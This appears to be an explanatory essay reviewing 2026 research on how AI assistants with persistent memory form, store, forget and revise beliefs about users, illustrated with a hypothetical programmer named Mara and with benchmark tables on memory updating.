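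*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause such failures. The researchers took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 51% of the failures but also made 15% of the correct answers wrong. The average score across all tasks and models rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores on coding tasks fell, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful work.

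Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. The harmful replies were not especially recent, so an assistant couldn't find them by position alone. Some of the improvements may be luck, because when the researchers ran 60 of the most influential edits three times each, only 72% had the same kind of effect every time.

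Answers that come before the evidence are also much more likely to be wrong. Across the main group of models in *PersonaChatBench*, 36% of the choices that assistants recorded in a first reply were wrong (18 of 50), compared with 2.0% of those they recorded later.

Models may commit early because training rewards them for giving a helpful answer on every turn. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) suggests this explanation after finding early commitment in models that interpret images. The test's instructions may also have contributed, because they told the models to either answer or ask one clarifying question each time.

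Training can reduce this failure. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that recovered 75–100% of the performance several models had lost on arithmetic problems. Repeating the facts also helps. In the study by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 93% with the full instruction, 59% when the instruction came in fragments, and 77% when the user restated all the fragments at the end.

Repetition can help even more when the assistant looks things up. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations in which ten models searched a collection of documents before answering. Spreading a question over several turns lowered answer quality by 16.3% when the system searched with only the user's latest message, and by 11.7% when it searched with all the user's messages. For some search methods, restating the earlier turns nearly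 eliminated this loss.

These tests all concern the requirements of a task within one conversation, and none measures a belief about a person over months. A new conversation normally gives the assistant a fresh start by clearing its earlier replies. Persistent memory partly removes that advantage because it carries what the assistant has learned into later conversations. This can help Mara's assistant remember her programming language, but it also carries over mistaken conclusions about her.

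### Evidence the assistant never sees

An assistant can also keep a wrong belief without misreading anything, because acting on the belief cuts off the evidence against it.

Suppose the assistant knows that bare code satisfies Mara half the time. Explanations would satisfy her 70% of the time, but the assistant doesn't know that and starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* tries, it estimates the success rate of explanations as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is one half before it has tried any. It always chooses the option with the higher estimate and tries an explanation when the two are tied.

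The first explanation fails with probability 0.3. The estimate then falls to one third, so bare code looks better and the assistant switches to it. Because the assistant offers no more explanations, it learns nothing more about them, and the estimate never changes. At least 30% of runs therefore lock in after one failed explanation.

A good start reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The assistant gives up as soon as failures outnumber successes, and the probability that this ever happens is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. When it does, the assistant has tried only 2.5 explanations on average by then. After that, Mara is satisfied 50% of the time instead of 70%.

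The assistant drew a reasonable conclusion from every answer it saw. But it considered only how each choice would affect the current answer, and overlooked that the choice also determined what it could learn. Better reasoning about the evidence it already has won't help unless something makes it try explanations again.

The opposite mistake corrects itself. If explanations would satisfy Mara only 30% of the time, the assistant would keep offering them until they failed too often, so it would always find out, again after 2.5 tries on average. Mistaken beliefs are therefore more likely to survive when they lead an assistant to avoid something than when they lead it to do something.

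The organisational theorist Jerker Denrell argued in 2005 that we tend to avoid people who make a bad first impression, so we rarely discover if we were wrong about them. We keep meeting people who make a good one, which gives us many chances to revise that impression. Negative impressions can therefore be too common even if everyone interprets their experiences correctly.

Recommender systems can have a similar effect on many people at once. In 2018 Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated systems that learned from choices their own recommendations had already influenced. Users' behaviour became more alike, but the recommendations served them no better. This result depends on how the simulated users were programmed to behave, however, and real people also hear about films and books from friends.

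Mara can break the loop even more directly by asking for an explanation. If she has a 5% chance of asking in any session, she has an 87% chance of asking at least once in 40 sessions. Language models also vary their answers, so she may occasionally get an explanation without asking. An assistant is therefore less likely than the learner in this example to get no contrary evidence at all.

But Mara has to realise that an explanation would help, which is hard if her code runs and she has never seen one. The assistant also has to treat her request as evidence about what she generally likes. If it treats every "why?" as an exception, it will answer the question and go back to bare code the next day.

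### What a summary leaves out

An assistant can lose the reasons to doubt a belief when it writes the belief down. Commitment is the step where the assistant adds a tentative interpretation of a user to the record that shapes later answers. For example, the line "Prefers code without explanation" contains the conclusion from Mara's first evening but not the doubt, the date or the source.

Losing the doubt makes the belief harder to overturn. If the assistant counts the evening once, the odds that Mara is terse by habit are 2 to 1, and one "why?" question would bring them below even. A model that later reads the flat statement may reasonably treat it as 95% certain, or 19 to 1, and three "why?" questions would then be needed to bring the odds below even.

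Without the date, the assistant can't tell whether the note might be outdated. Without the source, it can't tell whether Mara stated the preference or the system inferred it, or whether two similar notes come from the same evening.

Later summaries can build on the mistake. One might combine "prefers code without explanation" with the programming language Mara uses and describe her as an experienced developer. The assistant might then skip basic safety checks or use terms she doesn't know. If the next summary keeps only that description, even someone who doubts it will have trouble tracing it back to a single evening.

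Khemani's ChatGPT profile shows how a summary can do this. He had discussed Thailand and Turkey with ChatGPT as alternatives for a holiday, then chose Thailand in a conversation with his partner. The profile recorded travel to both countries, with overlapping dates, because the system's summary didn't distinguish between considering a trip and taking one. Connecting his email account, which contained bookings for Thailand, didn't correct the profile.

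The profile then influences the conversations used to update it. AI Engineer describes how ChatGPT adds the profile to each new conversation, and how a background process then updates the profile with new information from that conversation. Mara's assistant would give her bare code because of its note, and the process that updates the note would then read chats in which she received bare code and didn't object.

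Compressing a user's profile has a practical purpose. According to Khemani, his ChatGPT profile had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the system had to process all of it in every conversation. A longer profile takes more processing each time and could bury the useful details, so some information will inevitably be lost.

But a short profile can still record doubt. "Considered Turkey" is no longer than "visited Turkey", and "possibly prefers bare code (one late evening)" adds only a few words. Khemani also reports that Gemini stores each memory with the times it was created and last updated. A system could limit the damage further by rewriting a profile from the original conversations rather than from the previous version.

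Khemani's account is one person's observation of products whose internal workings are mostly hidden, and he got the full profile by prompting ChatGPT to reveal it. His account shows that this kind of error happens, but not how often.

### When the user adapts

The user can also change in ways that make a wrong belief look right. Suppose Mara adds "just the code" to her requests on the first evening because she is in a hurry. It works, so she keeps typing it. After a month she may type it out of habit, whether or not she would like an explanation. If so, her fiftieth request is no longer evidence of what she prefers, but the assistant may still count it.

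People seem to settle quickly into ways of talking to chatbots. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening messages of 139,535 conversations that 7,955 users had with ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what each user asked for from how the user phrased it. Longer-term users kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate, but within about five conversations they settled on only two to four ways of phrasing their requests. Different users settled on different habits, so they weren't all discovering the same best way to write a prompt.

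Users often repeated wording from their early conversations. Among those who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations, the word appeared in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for other users. All 13 words and phrases the researchers tested were 5.7 to 49.4 times as common later among people who had used them early. Almost any feature of a person's writing would show some difference. The letter "b", which the researchers included as a comparison, was 2.2 times as common.

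These figures are correlations, and Zhu and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from them. Someone polite by nature will write "please" in the first week and in the tenth, without the first week having caused anything. The researchers tried to allow for this with a statistical model in which each user has their own general tendency to use a word. But whether someone used the word early is also a fixed fact about that user, so the model can't cleanly separate the effect of early use from a habit the person already had.

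The data also don't show whether users were satisfied. A person who sticks to one phrasing may have found something that works, or may have accepted mediocre answers without knowing better ones were possible. And the study didn't test whether an assistant's beliefs about a user influence that user's habits. Its findings suggest that Mara could settle on a phrasing early, but not that her assistant's terse answers would be the reason.

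Habits can change when something noticeable happens. Of the users in the study, 246 had several conversations with GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when it became available. Their last requests to the old model closely resembled one another, but their first requests to the new one differed from these about as much as a new user's early requests differ from one another. If Mara's assistant received a major update, she might start experimenting again. The assistant could then learn more about what she wants from her first few requests after the update than from months of familiar ones, provided it didn't answer all the new requests from its old note.

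## Telling an exception from a lasting change

When Mara does something new, her assistant has to decide whether she has changed or is having an unusual day. If it forgets old evidence slowly, it will keep its old beliefs long after she has changed, but if it forgets quickly, one odd evening can overturn a correct belief.

An exception and the start of a lasting change can look identical when they happen. Mara's later behavior shows which one it was, but the assistant has to answer her before it can see that behavior.

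### How fast to forget

The simplest method is exponential forgetting. Each time a new observation arrives, the system multiplies the weight of every older one by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the latest observation has weight 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the system in effect remembers about 10 observations. A factor of 0.98 gives it a memory of about 50.

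Suppose Mara has always asked for code alone, then starts asking for an explanation every time. The assistant multiplies the weight of each past request by 0.9 whenever a new one arrives, and follows the preference with the most total weight. After *n* requests for explanations, their share of the weight is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes one half at the seventh request. The system's recovery time, the number of new observations it needs before it stops acting on an overturned belief, is therefore seven. With a factor of 0.98, it is 35.

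Now suppose instead that Mara has always liked explanations, and asks for bare code seven times on one hectic evening.

| | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations remembered | about 10 | about 50 |
| Requests needed to notice a real change | 7 | 35 |
| Weight on bare code after the hectic evening | 52% | 13% |

The faster system detects a real change five times sooner, but the hectic evening alone flips its belief. Counting each evening as one observation would prevent this, but a real change would then take seven evenings to register, or nearly two months if Mara visits once a week.

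How quickly an assistant should revise what it has recorded about someone depends on the kind of fact. A birthday never changes, a taste in code might change over a year, and a trip ends on a known date, so OpenAI's system can update a note about a trip to Singapore without any new evidence. If Mara is away for three months, a system that forgets only as new observations arrive will treat its last impression of her as current, while one that forgets as days pass may lose things that are still true.

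### Keeping two profiles

Instead of choosing a single speed, a system can keep a short-term profile that forgets quickly and a long-term profile that forgets slowly. After Mara's hectic evening, bare code has 52% of the weight in the short-term profile but only 13% in the long-term one. The assistant can follow the short-term profile for the rest of that evening and return to the long-term one in the next conversation. The assistant that Hao and colleagues tested similarly kept one summary of the user that lasted across sessions and another that reset.

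The gap between the profiles is also a sign that Mara's recent requests are unusual. If she then asks for seven explanations, the short-term figure drops to 25% and the gap starts to close. If she keeps asking for bare code, the long-term figure slowly rises to meet the short-term one. But the long-term profile still needs 35 requests to reflect a real change, so having two profiles limits the harm from exceptions but doesn't show when an exception has become permanent.

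### Modelling the change itself

Another approach, change detection, treats what Mara wants as a hidden state that the assistant can't observe directly and that may switch at any time. Before each session, the assistant allows for a possible switch:

*P*(terse now) = (1 − *h*) × *P*(terse last time) + *h* × *P*(not terse last time)

Here *h* is the probability that her taste has switched since the last session. The assistant then applies Bayes' rule to whatever she does. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) both describe an assistant's memory as tracking a hidden state in this way, though neither paper's system calculates the probabilities.

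Allowing for a switch keeps the assistant from becoming too certain. Suppose, as before, that a request for bare code doubles the odds that Mara is terse by habit, and a "why?" question cuts them to a third. After 30 separate, unhurried sessions of bare code, a learner that assumes her taste is fixed reaches odds of about a billion to one. It would then need 19 sessions with "why?" questions before the odds fell below even.

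With *h* = 0.02, the probability levels off at 0.98, no matter how long she keeps asking for bare code. One "why?" lowers it to 0.89, a second to 0.70 and a third to 0.43. If she asks for bare code again after the first "why?", it rises to 0.93. The assistant therefore treats a single "why?" as a probable exception, but three in a row as a probable change.

But the designer still has to choose *h*, which works much like a forgetting rate. With *h* = 0.2, the probability levels off at 0.82, and a single "why?" lowers it to 0.43.

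A better model also includes exceptions. Suppose Mara has liked explanations for months, then asks for only code in one session. If she has a deadline in one session out of five and her taste changes in one out of fifty, and both would explain the request equally well, a deadline is ten times as likely as a change. If her taste has changed, she will probably want only code next time too, say with probability 0.8. If she had a deadline, the probability is 0.2, because she would need another deadline. A second session of only code therefore multiplies the odds of a lasting change by 4, from 1:10 to 4:10, and a third raises them to 16:10.

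Some people have long stretches of deadlines, though. If a hurried session is followed by another with probability 0.7, each further session of bare code multiplies the odds of a lasting change by only 0.8/0.7 = 1.14, and the assistant needs 18 more of them instead of two. The amount of evidence the assistant needs before it infers a lasting change therefore depends on how long this person's exceptions usually last.

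### A buffer for unconfirmed readings

Kim, Shah and Wang (2026), in *Not Yet in the Profile*, measured how often users returned to normal after an apparent change of taste. In a set of Amazon book ratings, 6.3% of all ratings were low ones in a genre the user usually rated highly. After 64% of these low ratings, the user gave the same genre at least four stars out of five within the next ten interactions. The same happened after 78% of high ratings.

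Low ratings are thus usually exceptions, but the gap suggests that some mark a real loss of interest. Suppose people who had lost interest in a genre never rated it highly in those ten interactions, and everyone else behaved as people do after a high rating. About 18% of the low ratings would then mark a lasting change. The estimate is rough because someone who has lost interest in fantasy may still love one fantasy novel. Even so, a system that recorded a change after every low rating would probably be wrong most of the time, though ignoring all low ratings would mean missing some real changes.

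New interests were ambiguous too. When people gave a film a tag they had never used before, they used that tag again in 63% of cases, compared with 77% for tags they had already used. On a question-and-answer site, people asked another question in 55% of the communities that were new to them, compared with 88% of the familiar ones.

Kim and colleagues built a system that keeps three separate records for each user:

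- The Profile is a short description, with room for roughly 100 words in the book task. It contains claims that have enough support, each marked as general or as limited to a named situation.
- The Buffer holds readings that are still unconfirmed, with the evidence for and against them and a note of what would settle the matter.
- The Rulebook holds rules for interpreting this particular user, such as how many consistent observations to wait for.

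A language model called the manager maintains all three. A second model predicts the user's ratings or answers their questions. It receives only the Profile, so an unconfirmed reading in the Buffer can't influence its predictions or answers.

In the paper's example, a fantasy fan gives a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five. The fan may be tiring of fantasy, or may just not care for drawing guides. A system that has to decide at once could write the wrong conclusion into the profile. The manager can keep both explanations in the Buffer until the fan gives five stars to a fantasy novel and three to another drawing guide, which suggests the second explanation is right.

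After Mara's first session, a note in the Buffer could read "may prefer bare code; three requests on one late evening; a request on a quiet day would help settle it". Her Profile would not contain anything about explanations yet.

The manager decides whether to add, edit or delete an entry, or to promote one from the Buffer to the Profile. It does this by reasoning in words, without calculating how likely each interpretation is.

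### Training with hindsight

Teaching a model when to wait is hard because the benefit appears only later. The predicting model never sees the Buffer, so putting a reading there doesn't change the next prediction. If Kim and colleagues had rewarded the manager only for improving that prediction, it would have received no reward for waiting.

The researchers used the later parts of recorded histories instead. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote example decisions for the manager. For some, it was given only what the user had done so far, and for others it was also given everything the user did afterwards. The researchers discarded examples that made the next prediction worse and trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the rest. One copy, the teacher, is given the user's later actions, and the other, the student, works without them.

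In the second stage, the student managed other users' records by itself. As the student wrote each decision, the teacher calculated the probability of each possible next word, given the rest of that user's history. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's and rewarded the student for improving the next prediction. Once trained, the student runs without the teacher or access to future behaviour.

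A model trained with hindsight could learn to guess things that the evidence so far doesn't support, as probably happened with training on correct answers in the flight experiment. Kim and colleagues therefore told the teacher not to write facts that could be known only from the future. Without this instruction, results were worse on every measure. For example, accuracy at predicting film tags fell from 53.1% to 51.5%. Results were also worse on every measure when the teacher couldn't see the future, so hindsight helped the student.

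### What the buffer gained

The researchers compared their system with others on three tasks: predicting how many stars a user would give a book, predicting which tag a user would give a film, and answering a user's question. All the profiles had the same size limit.

| | Average error in book ratings (stars) | Film tags predicted correctly | Answer quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.743 | 46.1% | 0.398 |
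| Best profile written once and never changed | 0.655 | 50.6% | 0.402 |
| Best rival method that updates a profile | 0.594 | 49.9% | 0.341 |
| Kim and colleagues' system | 0.580 | 53.1% | 0.416 |
| User's full history | 0.571 | 51.9% | 0.443 |

The system did modestly better than the best rival on all three tasks. Giving the predicting model the full history worked better on two of them, but that history was 9 to 24 times as long as the Profile.

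On film tags and questions, every profile written once and never updated beat every rival profile that was updated. Some of the rival methods had far less training data than in their original studies, so these results may understate what they can do. Still, the results show that poor updating can be worse than none. An assistant that revises its notes about Mara after every session won't necessarily know her better than one that wrote them in the first week and stopped.

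The Buffer and Rulebook should help most just after an ambiguous event. Kim and colleagues tested this on the five interactions that followed a low rating in a well-liked genre, a new tag or a question in a new community. For books, the average error was 0.687 with the full system and 0.734 with a version trained in the same way but without them. Across all ratings, the errors were 0.580 and 0.596, so the two components reduced the error by about three times as much after ambiguous events. They also helped more after ambiguous events on the question task, but not on film tags.

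The Buffer and Rulebook worked much better together than apart. With a Buffer but no Rulebook, the error in book ratings was 0.604, slightly worse than with neither, possibly because a list of unconfirmed readings is of little use without some idea of when this user's behaviour should confirm them. Replacing each user's Rulebook with that of another person, chosen at random, raised the error from 0.580 to 0.602. This suggests that the rules captured something specific to each user, although part of the rise may come from a mismatch with the rest of the user's records.

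Most readings in the Buffer were never resolved. In the book task, the manager added 942 readings and promoted only 21 to the Profile, and 739 were still waiting at the end. About 15% of the changes to the Profile cited an entry in the Buffer, so the readings had some use, but in practice the Buffer served mainly as a store of evidence. The histories had at most 105 interactions, but an assistant used for years would need some way to clear out old, unresolved readings.

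The study has other limits. Kim and colleagues used old records, so nobody reacted to what the system did. They trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance. Their tasks were also easier than Mara's case because the manager received the user's actual rating or tag soon after each prediction, while Mara's assistant may wait months to find out whether an answer served her well.

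### Storing doubts as probabilities

Kim and colleagues withhold uncertain interpretations from the model that answers. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead stores competing conclusions with a probability for each and shows them all to that model.

The paper's example is a program that tries to use an online service several times and gets no reply. An ordinary memory system would record that the service has failed, so the program would avoid it and never detect that it was only busy. If the memory records that the service may have failed or may just be busy, the program has a reason to try again.

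When new evidence supports a conclusion, the system raises its probability *p* by a rule known as noisy-OR:

*new p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)

A language model rates the strength of the evidence, *s*, from 0 to 1. The system caps the result at 0.99. If new evidence supports a rival conclusion, *p* drops to 0.25.

In Mara's case, the rule would raise the probability that she prefers bare code too quickly. If each of her three requests had a strength of 0.7, the probability would go from 0.70 to 0.91 and then 0.97 in one evening, because noisy-OR treats the requests as independent.

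The rule would also lower the probability too quickly. If the system took a single "why?" to mean that Mara likes explanations, the probability that she prefers bare code would drop to 0.25, whether the earlier evidence came from one hurried evening or ten unhurried days. One more request for bare code would then raise it to 0.78. Liao and colleagues describe these numbers as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities, and the system keeps the earlier values, so a designer could replace the rule with a more gradual one.

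The system's treatment of forgetting is more promising. When it searches its memory, it lowers the priority of entries it hasn't updated recently but leaves their probabilities alone, so an old belief is less likely to come up but remains just as credible. However, the priority can fall too quickly. In the tests on conversations, it halved at every step, so a food allergy mentioned once could soon rank below much less important notes.

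On questions about long conversations, the system scored 42.4 out of 100 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 41.0 for the best published rival. In a text-based game about household tasks, it corrected nearly twice as many planted false memories as a memory that stored single conclusions, and needed 4.75 steps on average. But these tests concern facts with a right answer, such as where an object is, and they don't show how well the method would follow someone's changing tastes.

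### Writing down evidence, scope and status

HabitusMem records uncertainty in words. Each record has four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations in which it applies, and its status. A claim can be active, superseded by a newer preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. For Mara, a record could read "wants code without explanation; three requests on one evening; that evening only; active".

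For each request, the system writes these records again from the original history, so a mistake in one summary doesn't carry over into the next. It selects only the claims that matter for that request.

Lu and colleagues tested it on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences sometimes changed. With Qwen3.5-397B as the answering model, accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 48.9% for the best competing memory system and 56.9% when the model had the full history. Most of this gain came from learning to write for the current request, and accuracy fell to 40.0% when the system couldn't see it. The labels for evidence, scope and status added only 1.3 percentage points over plain bullet points.

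Small, controlled tests show why the labels helped so little. When a newer preference had replaced an old one, both answering models were right in nine cases out of ten. When the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, Qwen was right in only one case out of ten and DeepSeek V4 Flash in two, even though the records marked the retraction every time. DeepSeek was also right in only two cases out of ten when the user was alone and the preference applied only around other people.

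A note such as "possibly prefers bare code (one late evening)" therefore records the doubt, but the answering model may still treat the preference as settled. Keeping the tentative preference out of that model's input, as Kim and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but then the assistant can't mention the possibility to Mara or ask her about it.

### When a remark quietly makes a memory obsolete

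People often reveal a change without announcing it. In an example from *STALE*, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a leg broken playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling to work that week.

Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios like this and hid the two relevant conversations among many unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in total. In half of the scenarios, both remarks are about the same fact, such as when someone says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, the way the broken leg affects the commute.

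Each scenario was tested with three kinds of question. The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work. The second takes the old belief for granted, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that depends on the current situation, such as a commuting plan for the week.

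| | Asked directly | Question assumes the old belief | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem (a memory system) | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem (the researchers' prototype) | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any existing model or memory system. It usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it directly, but accepted the same belief most of the time when it was built into the question. This matters for Mara because she will rarely ask what her assistant believes. If she has grown used to bare code, she may write "just the code, as usual", and the assistant would have to notice that "as usual" may no longer describe what she needs.

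Indirect changes, where a change in one fact affects another, were harder. On direct questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 92% of the time when both remarks concerned the same fact and 69% of the time when the change was indirect.

LightMem retrieved the newer evidence for 67.8% of the ordinary requests but still answered 78.6% of those requests wrongly. The problem began when it stored the new conversation. It found the outdated memory among its closest matches in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of these memories as needing an update, so both the old and new versions stayed in memory.

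CUPMem handles the conflict at this earlier stage, when a new conversation arrives. It looks for old memories that the conversation might affect, including ones on related subjects, and keeps, retires or replaces each one. It can also mark a fact as currently unknown, so that the assistant neither relies on the old belief nor invents a new one. With the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMem was much less successful at applying the new information to ordinary requests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did better.

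*STALE* tests whether a system notices a change, but not whether it can tell a lasting change from an exception. A system that permanently deletes the memory that a user cycles after they break a leg could pass the test, but be wrong by the summer, when the leg has healed. Some of the evidence is also ambiguous. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a desert scorpion in their boot during a dry heatwave. The test's correct answer is that they no longer live in Portland, but they could have been on holiday. A cautious assistant would keep both possibilities open, as it should with Mara's first evening.

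### Newer models and longer histories

These results date from May 2026, and models have improved quickly since then. In September, *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) still cited 55.2% as the best model's score. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better, but no one seems to have published their scores on the whole test.

*TRACE*, a paper by Xiong, Zhang and colleagues on AI agents that leave a team and later rejoin it, gives partial results. They used only the scenarios with indirect changes and adapted them to this setting, so their figures aren't comparable with 55.2%. Their method checks each old memory against what happened while the agent was away before letting the agent use it. With Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 88.8%, against 70.3% for the best rival in the main comparison. With Qwen3.5-122B, the scores were 52.3% and 30.0%.

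Both extreme policies did badly in the same experiment. Restoring all of an agent's old memories gave scores between 6% and 8%, depending on the model, and starting again with an empty memory gave between 9% and 16%. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem scored 80.6% and the new method scored 58.9%, but CUPMem's careful updating used about four times as many tokens, roughly two million per scenario.

Other tests measure updating over longer periods. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, which simulates up to three months of conversations with ten users. Over three months, each user had about 2,000 sessions, and 37% of the changes to what the assistant should remember were updates or deletions.

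Memora takes marks off for using outdated information:

*score* = *share of current facts included* − *w* × *share of outdated facts used*

The weight *w* is the number of outdated facts the answer should avoid divided by the total number of facts checked. The score can't fall below zero. Suppose a film recommendation should reflect two current preferences and avoid two old ones. An answer that reflects all four would get full marks on an ordinary memory test but only 0.5 here.

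The average penalty for the six memory systems in the test grew from 18.2 points over one week to 29.5 over three months, on a scale of 300. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong recommendations from the best of these systems, and 16 relied on outdated memories. *When Memory Spans Months*, by Genies, the company that developed Memora, mentions spot checks on newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and calls the overall results humbling.

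Replacing a fact is easier than working out what follows from the replacement. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) lists GPT-5 mini's scores on a test in which newer facts contradict older ones in a very long text. The model was right 78% of the time when a question needed only one fact, but 28% when it had to combine several. Systems may also lose track of where a fact came from. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), all six memory systems were much better at giving a fact's current value than at identifying its source.

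A system can be good at replacing old preferences but bad at keeping those that apply only in certain situations. *EMIR²* (2026) reports that LangMem answered 50% of questions correctly when a newer memory replaced an older one, but only 16% when the right answer depended on the circumstances. Mem0 showed the opposite pattern, with 12% and 77%. If Mara wants only code at work but explanations at home, LangMem might keep overwriting one preference with the other. Mem0 might keep treating her old preference as current after she has changed her mind.

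## Acting, asking and holding back while the belief is unsettled

Mara's assistant has to answer her next request before it knows whether she is terse by habit. It can believe there is a 67% chance that she is and still explain its code, just as people carry umbrellas when it will probably stay dry. How sure it needs to be before acting on the belief depends on what it could gain or lose.

Suppose that acting on a belief brings a benefit *B* if the belief is right and a cost *C* if it is wrong, both compared with holding back. If the belief has probability *p*, the average gain from acting is

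*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

For Mara, acting means leaving out explanations by default, and holding back means including them. Bare code saves her some scrolling if she is terse by habit, but otherwise it may leave her with a program she can't repair. If that harm is four times as large as the saving, the threshold for acting is 4/5, or 0.8. An assistant that counted her first evening as three observations would reach 0.89 and stop explaining, while one that counted it as a single observation would reach 0.67 and keep explaining.

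Each action has its own probability threshold. A probability of 0.67 is enough to justify shortening an explanation if a mistake would do no more harm than a correct guess would do good, because the threshold is then at most 0.5. The same probability is too low to justify dropping a warning that a command will erase her database if a mistake would do 99 times as much harm as a correct guess would do good, because that threshold is 0.99.

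Someone has to choose *B* and *C*, and their own interests can bias the choice. A company could be tempted to underestimate the harm of leaving things out, because short answers cost less to generate.

### Answers that suit both readings

The threshold applies to a choice between two options, but an assistant often has more. It could give Mara the code first, with two lines of explanation underneath. Suppose this brings 0.8 of the benefit if she prefers terse answers, because she can skip the explanation, and loses 0.5 if she doesn't, because she wanted more explanation.

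| Average gain over a full explanation (*B* = 1, *C* = 4) | Probability 0.67 | Probability 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare code | −0.67 | 0.44 |
| Code with two lines of explanation | 0.37 | 0.66 |

The two-line answer is better in both cases. Bare code is best only when the probability is above about 0.95, so a good compromise raises the threshold for acting on the belief.

Some choices allow no compromise. An assistant can't book Mara both an aisle seat and a window seat, but it may still be able to make a choice she can reverse. If easy correction reduced the harm of a wrong choice from four times the benefit of a right one to an equal amount, the confidence needed to act would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Trying bare code is less reversible than it looks, though, because Mara may not discover the mistake until her program breaks.

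### Exploring on purpose

In the earlier example where explanations would have satisfied Mara 70% of the time and bare code only 50%, the assistant could give up on explanations after one failure. A simple remedy is to keep trying an explanation in one session out of ten. The assistant would then need 2.5 more explanations on average before successes equalled failures, which would take about 25 sessions. After that, it would go back to offering explanations regularly.

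The experiment does little harm if the original belief was right. If explanations would satisfy Mara only 30% of the time, trying them in one session out of ten lowers her average satisfaction from 50% to 48%.

A better method explores more when the assistant is less certain. Spotify's podcast system does this by drawing a plausible value for each option and choosing the option with the highest value. If Mara's assistant did the same, and began by treating every success rate for explanations as equally likely, it would still offer an explanation 25% of the time after one failure, but only 1.6% of the time after five failures in a row.

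Users may dislike being experimented on and may want a predictable assistant. Microsoft's guidelines for AI products recommend learning from what users do but limiting disruptive changes when the system adapts. Exploration is easiest to defend when every option is acceptable and the user can see the alternative. An explanation collapsed under the code, which Mara can open or ignore, meets both conditions. An assistant shouldn't vary its advice about medication as an experiment.

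### What a question is worth

The assistant could also ask Mara what she wants. The value of a question is how much the answer is expected to improve later decisions, minus the burden of the interruption.

At a probability of 0.67, the two-line answer has an average gain of 0.37. If Mara told the assistant which reading was right, it could give her bare code if she was terse and a full explanation if she wasn't, for an average gain of 0.67. Her answer would therefore add 0.30 per request. If the interruption subtracts 0.5, asking is worthwhile only when the answer will apply to two or more requests. At a probability of 0.99, her answer would add only 0.04 per request, and it would take 13 requests to make up for the interruption.

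This assumes that she answers accurately and that her tastes don't change. When she is rushing to meet a deadline, she might reply "always just the code" to get rid of the question. The assistant would do better to ask when she is less busy, or to ask something easier to answer, such as whether she will have to maintain the program herself.

### Asking before and learning after

Questions help when the assistant knows it is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) combines questions with corrections. The paper's system, PAHF, first searches its notes about the user and asks a question if the notes don't settle what to do. It then acts, and revises the notes if the user corrects it.

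In one example, a robot asks Kate what she likes to drink, and she says Coke. The next day it brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she says she prefers tea at those times. Later her taste changes to coffee. The robot wouldn't have asked about the exception or the change, because its notes already seemed to answer the question.

Liang and colleagues tested the system with simulated users on two tasks. In one, a household robot fetched and put away objects for 40 users. In the other, an assistant chose one of three products, or none, for 20 users. The systems learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the systems learn again, and retested them.

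| Tasks done correctly | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the change, the robot that relied on questions did worse than one with no memory. Its notes made every request look clear, so it rarely asked anything, even though it was often wrong. Questions alone worked better in the shopping task, but corrections helped more than questions in both tasks.

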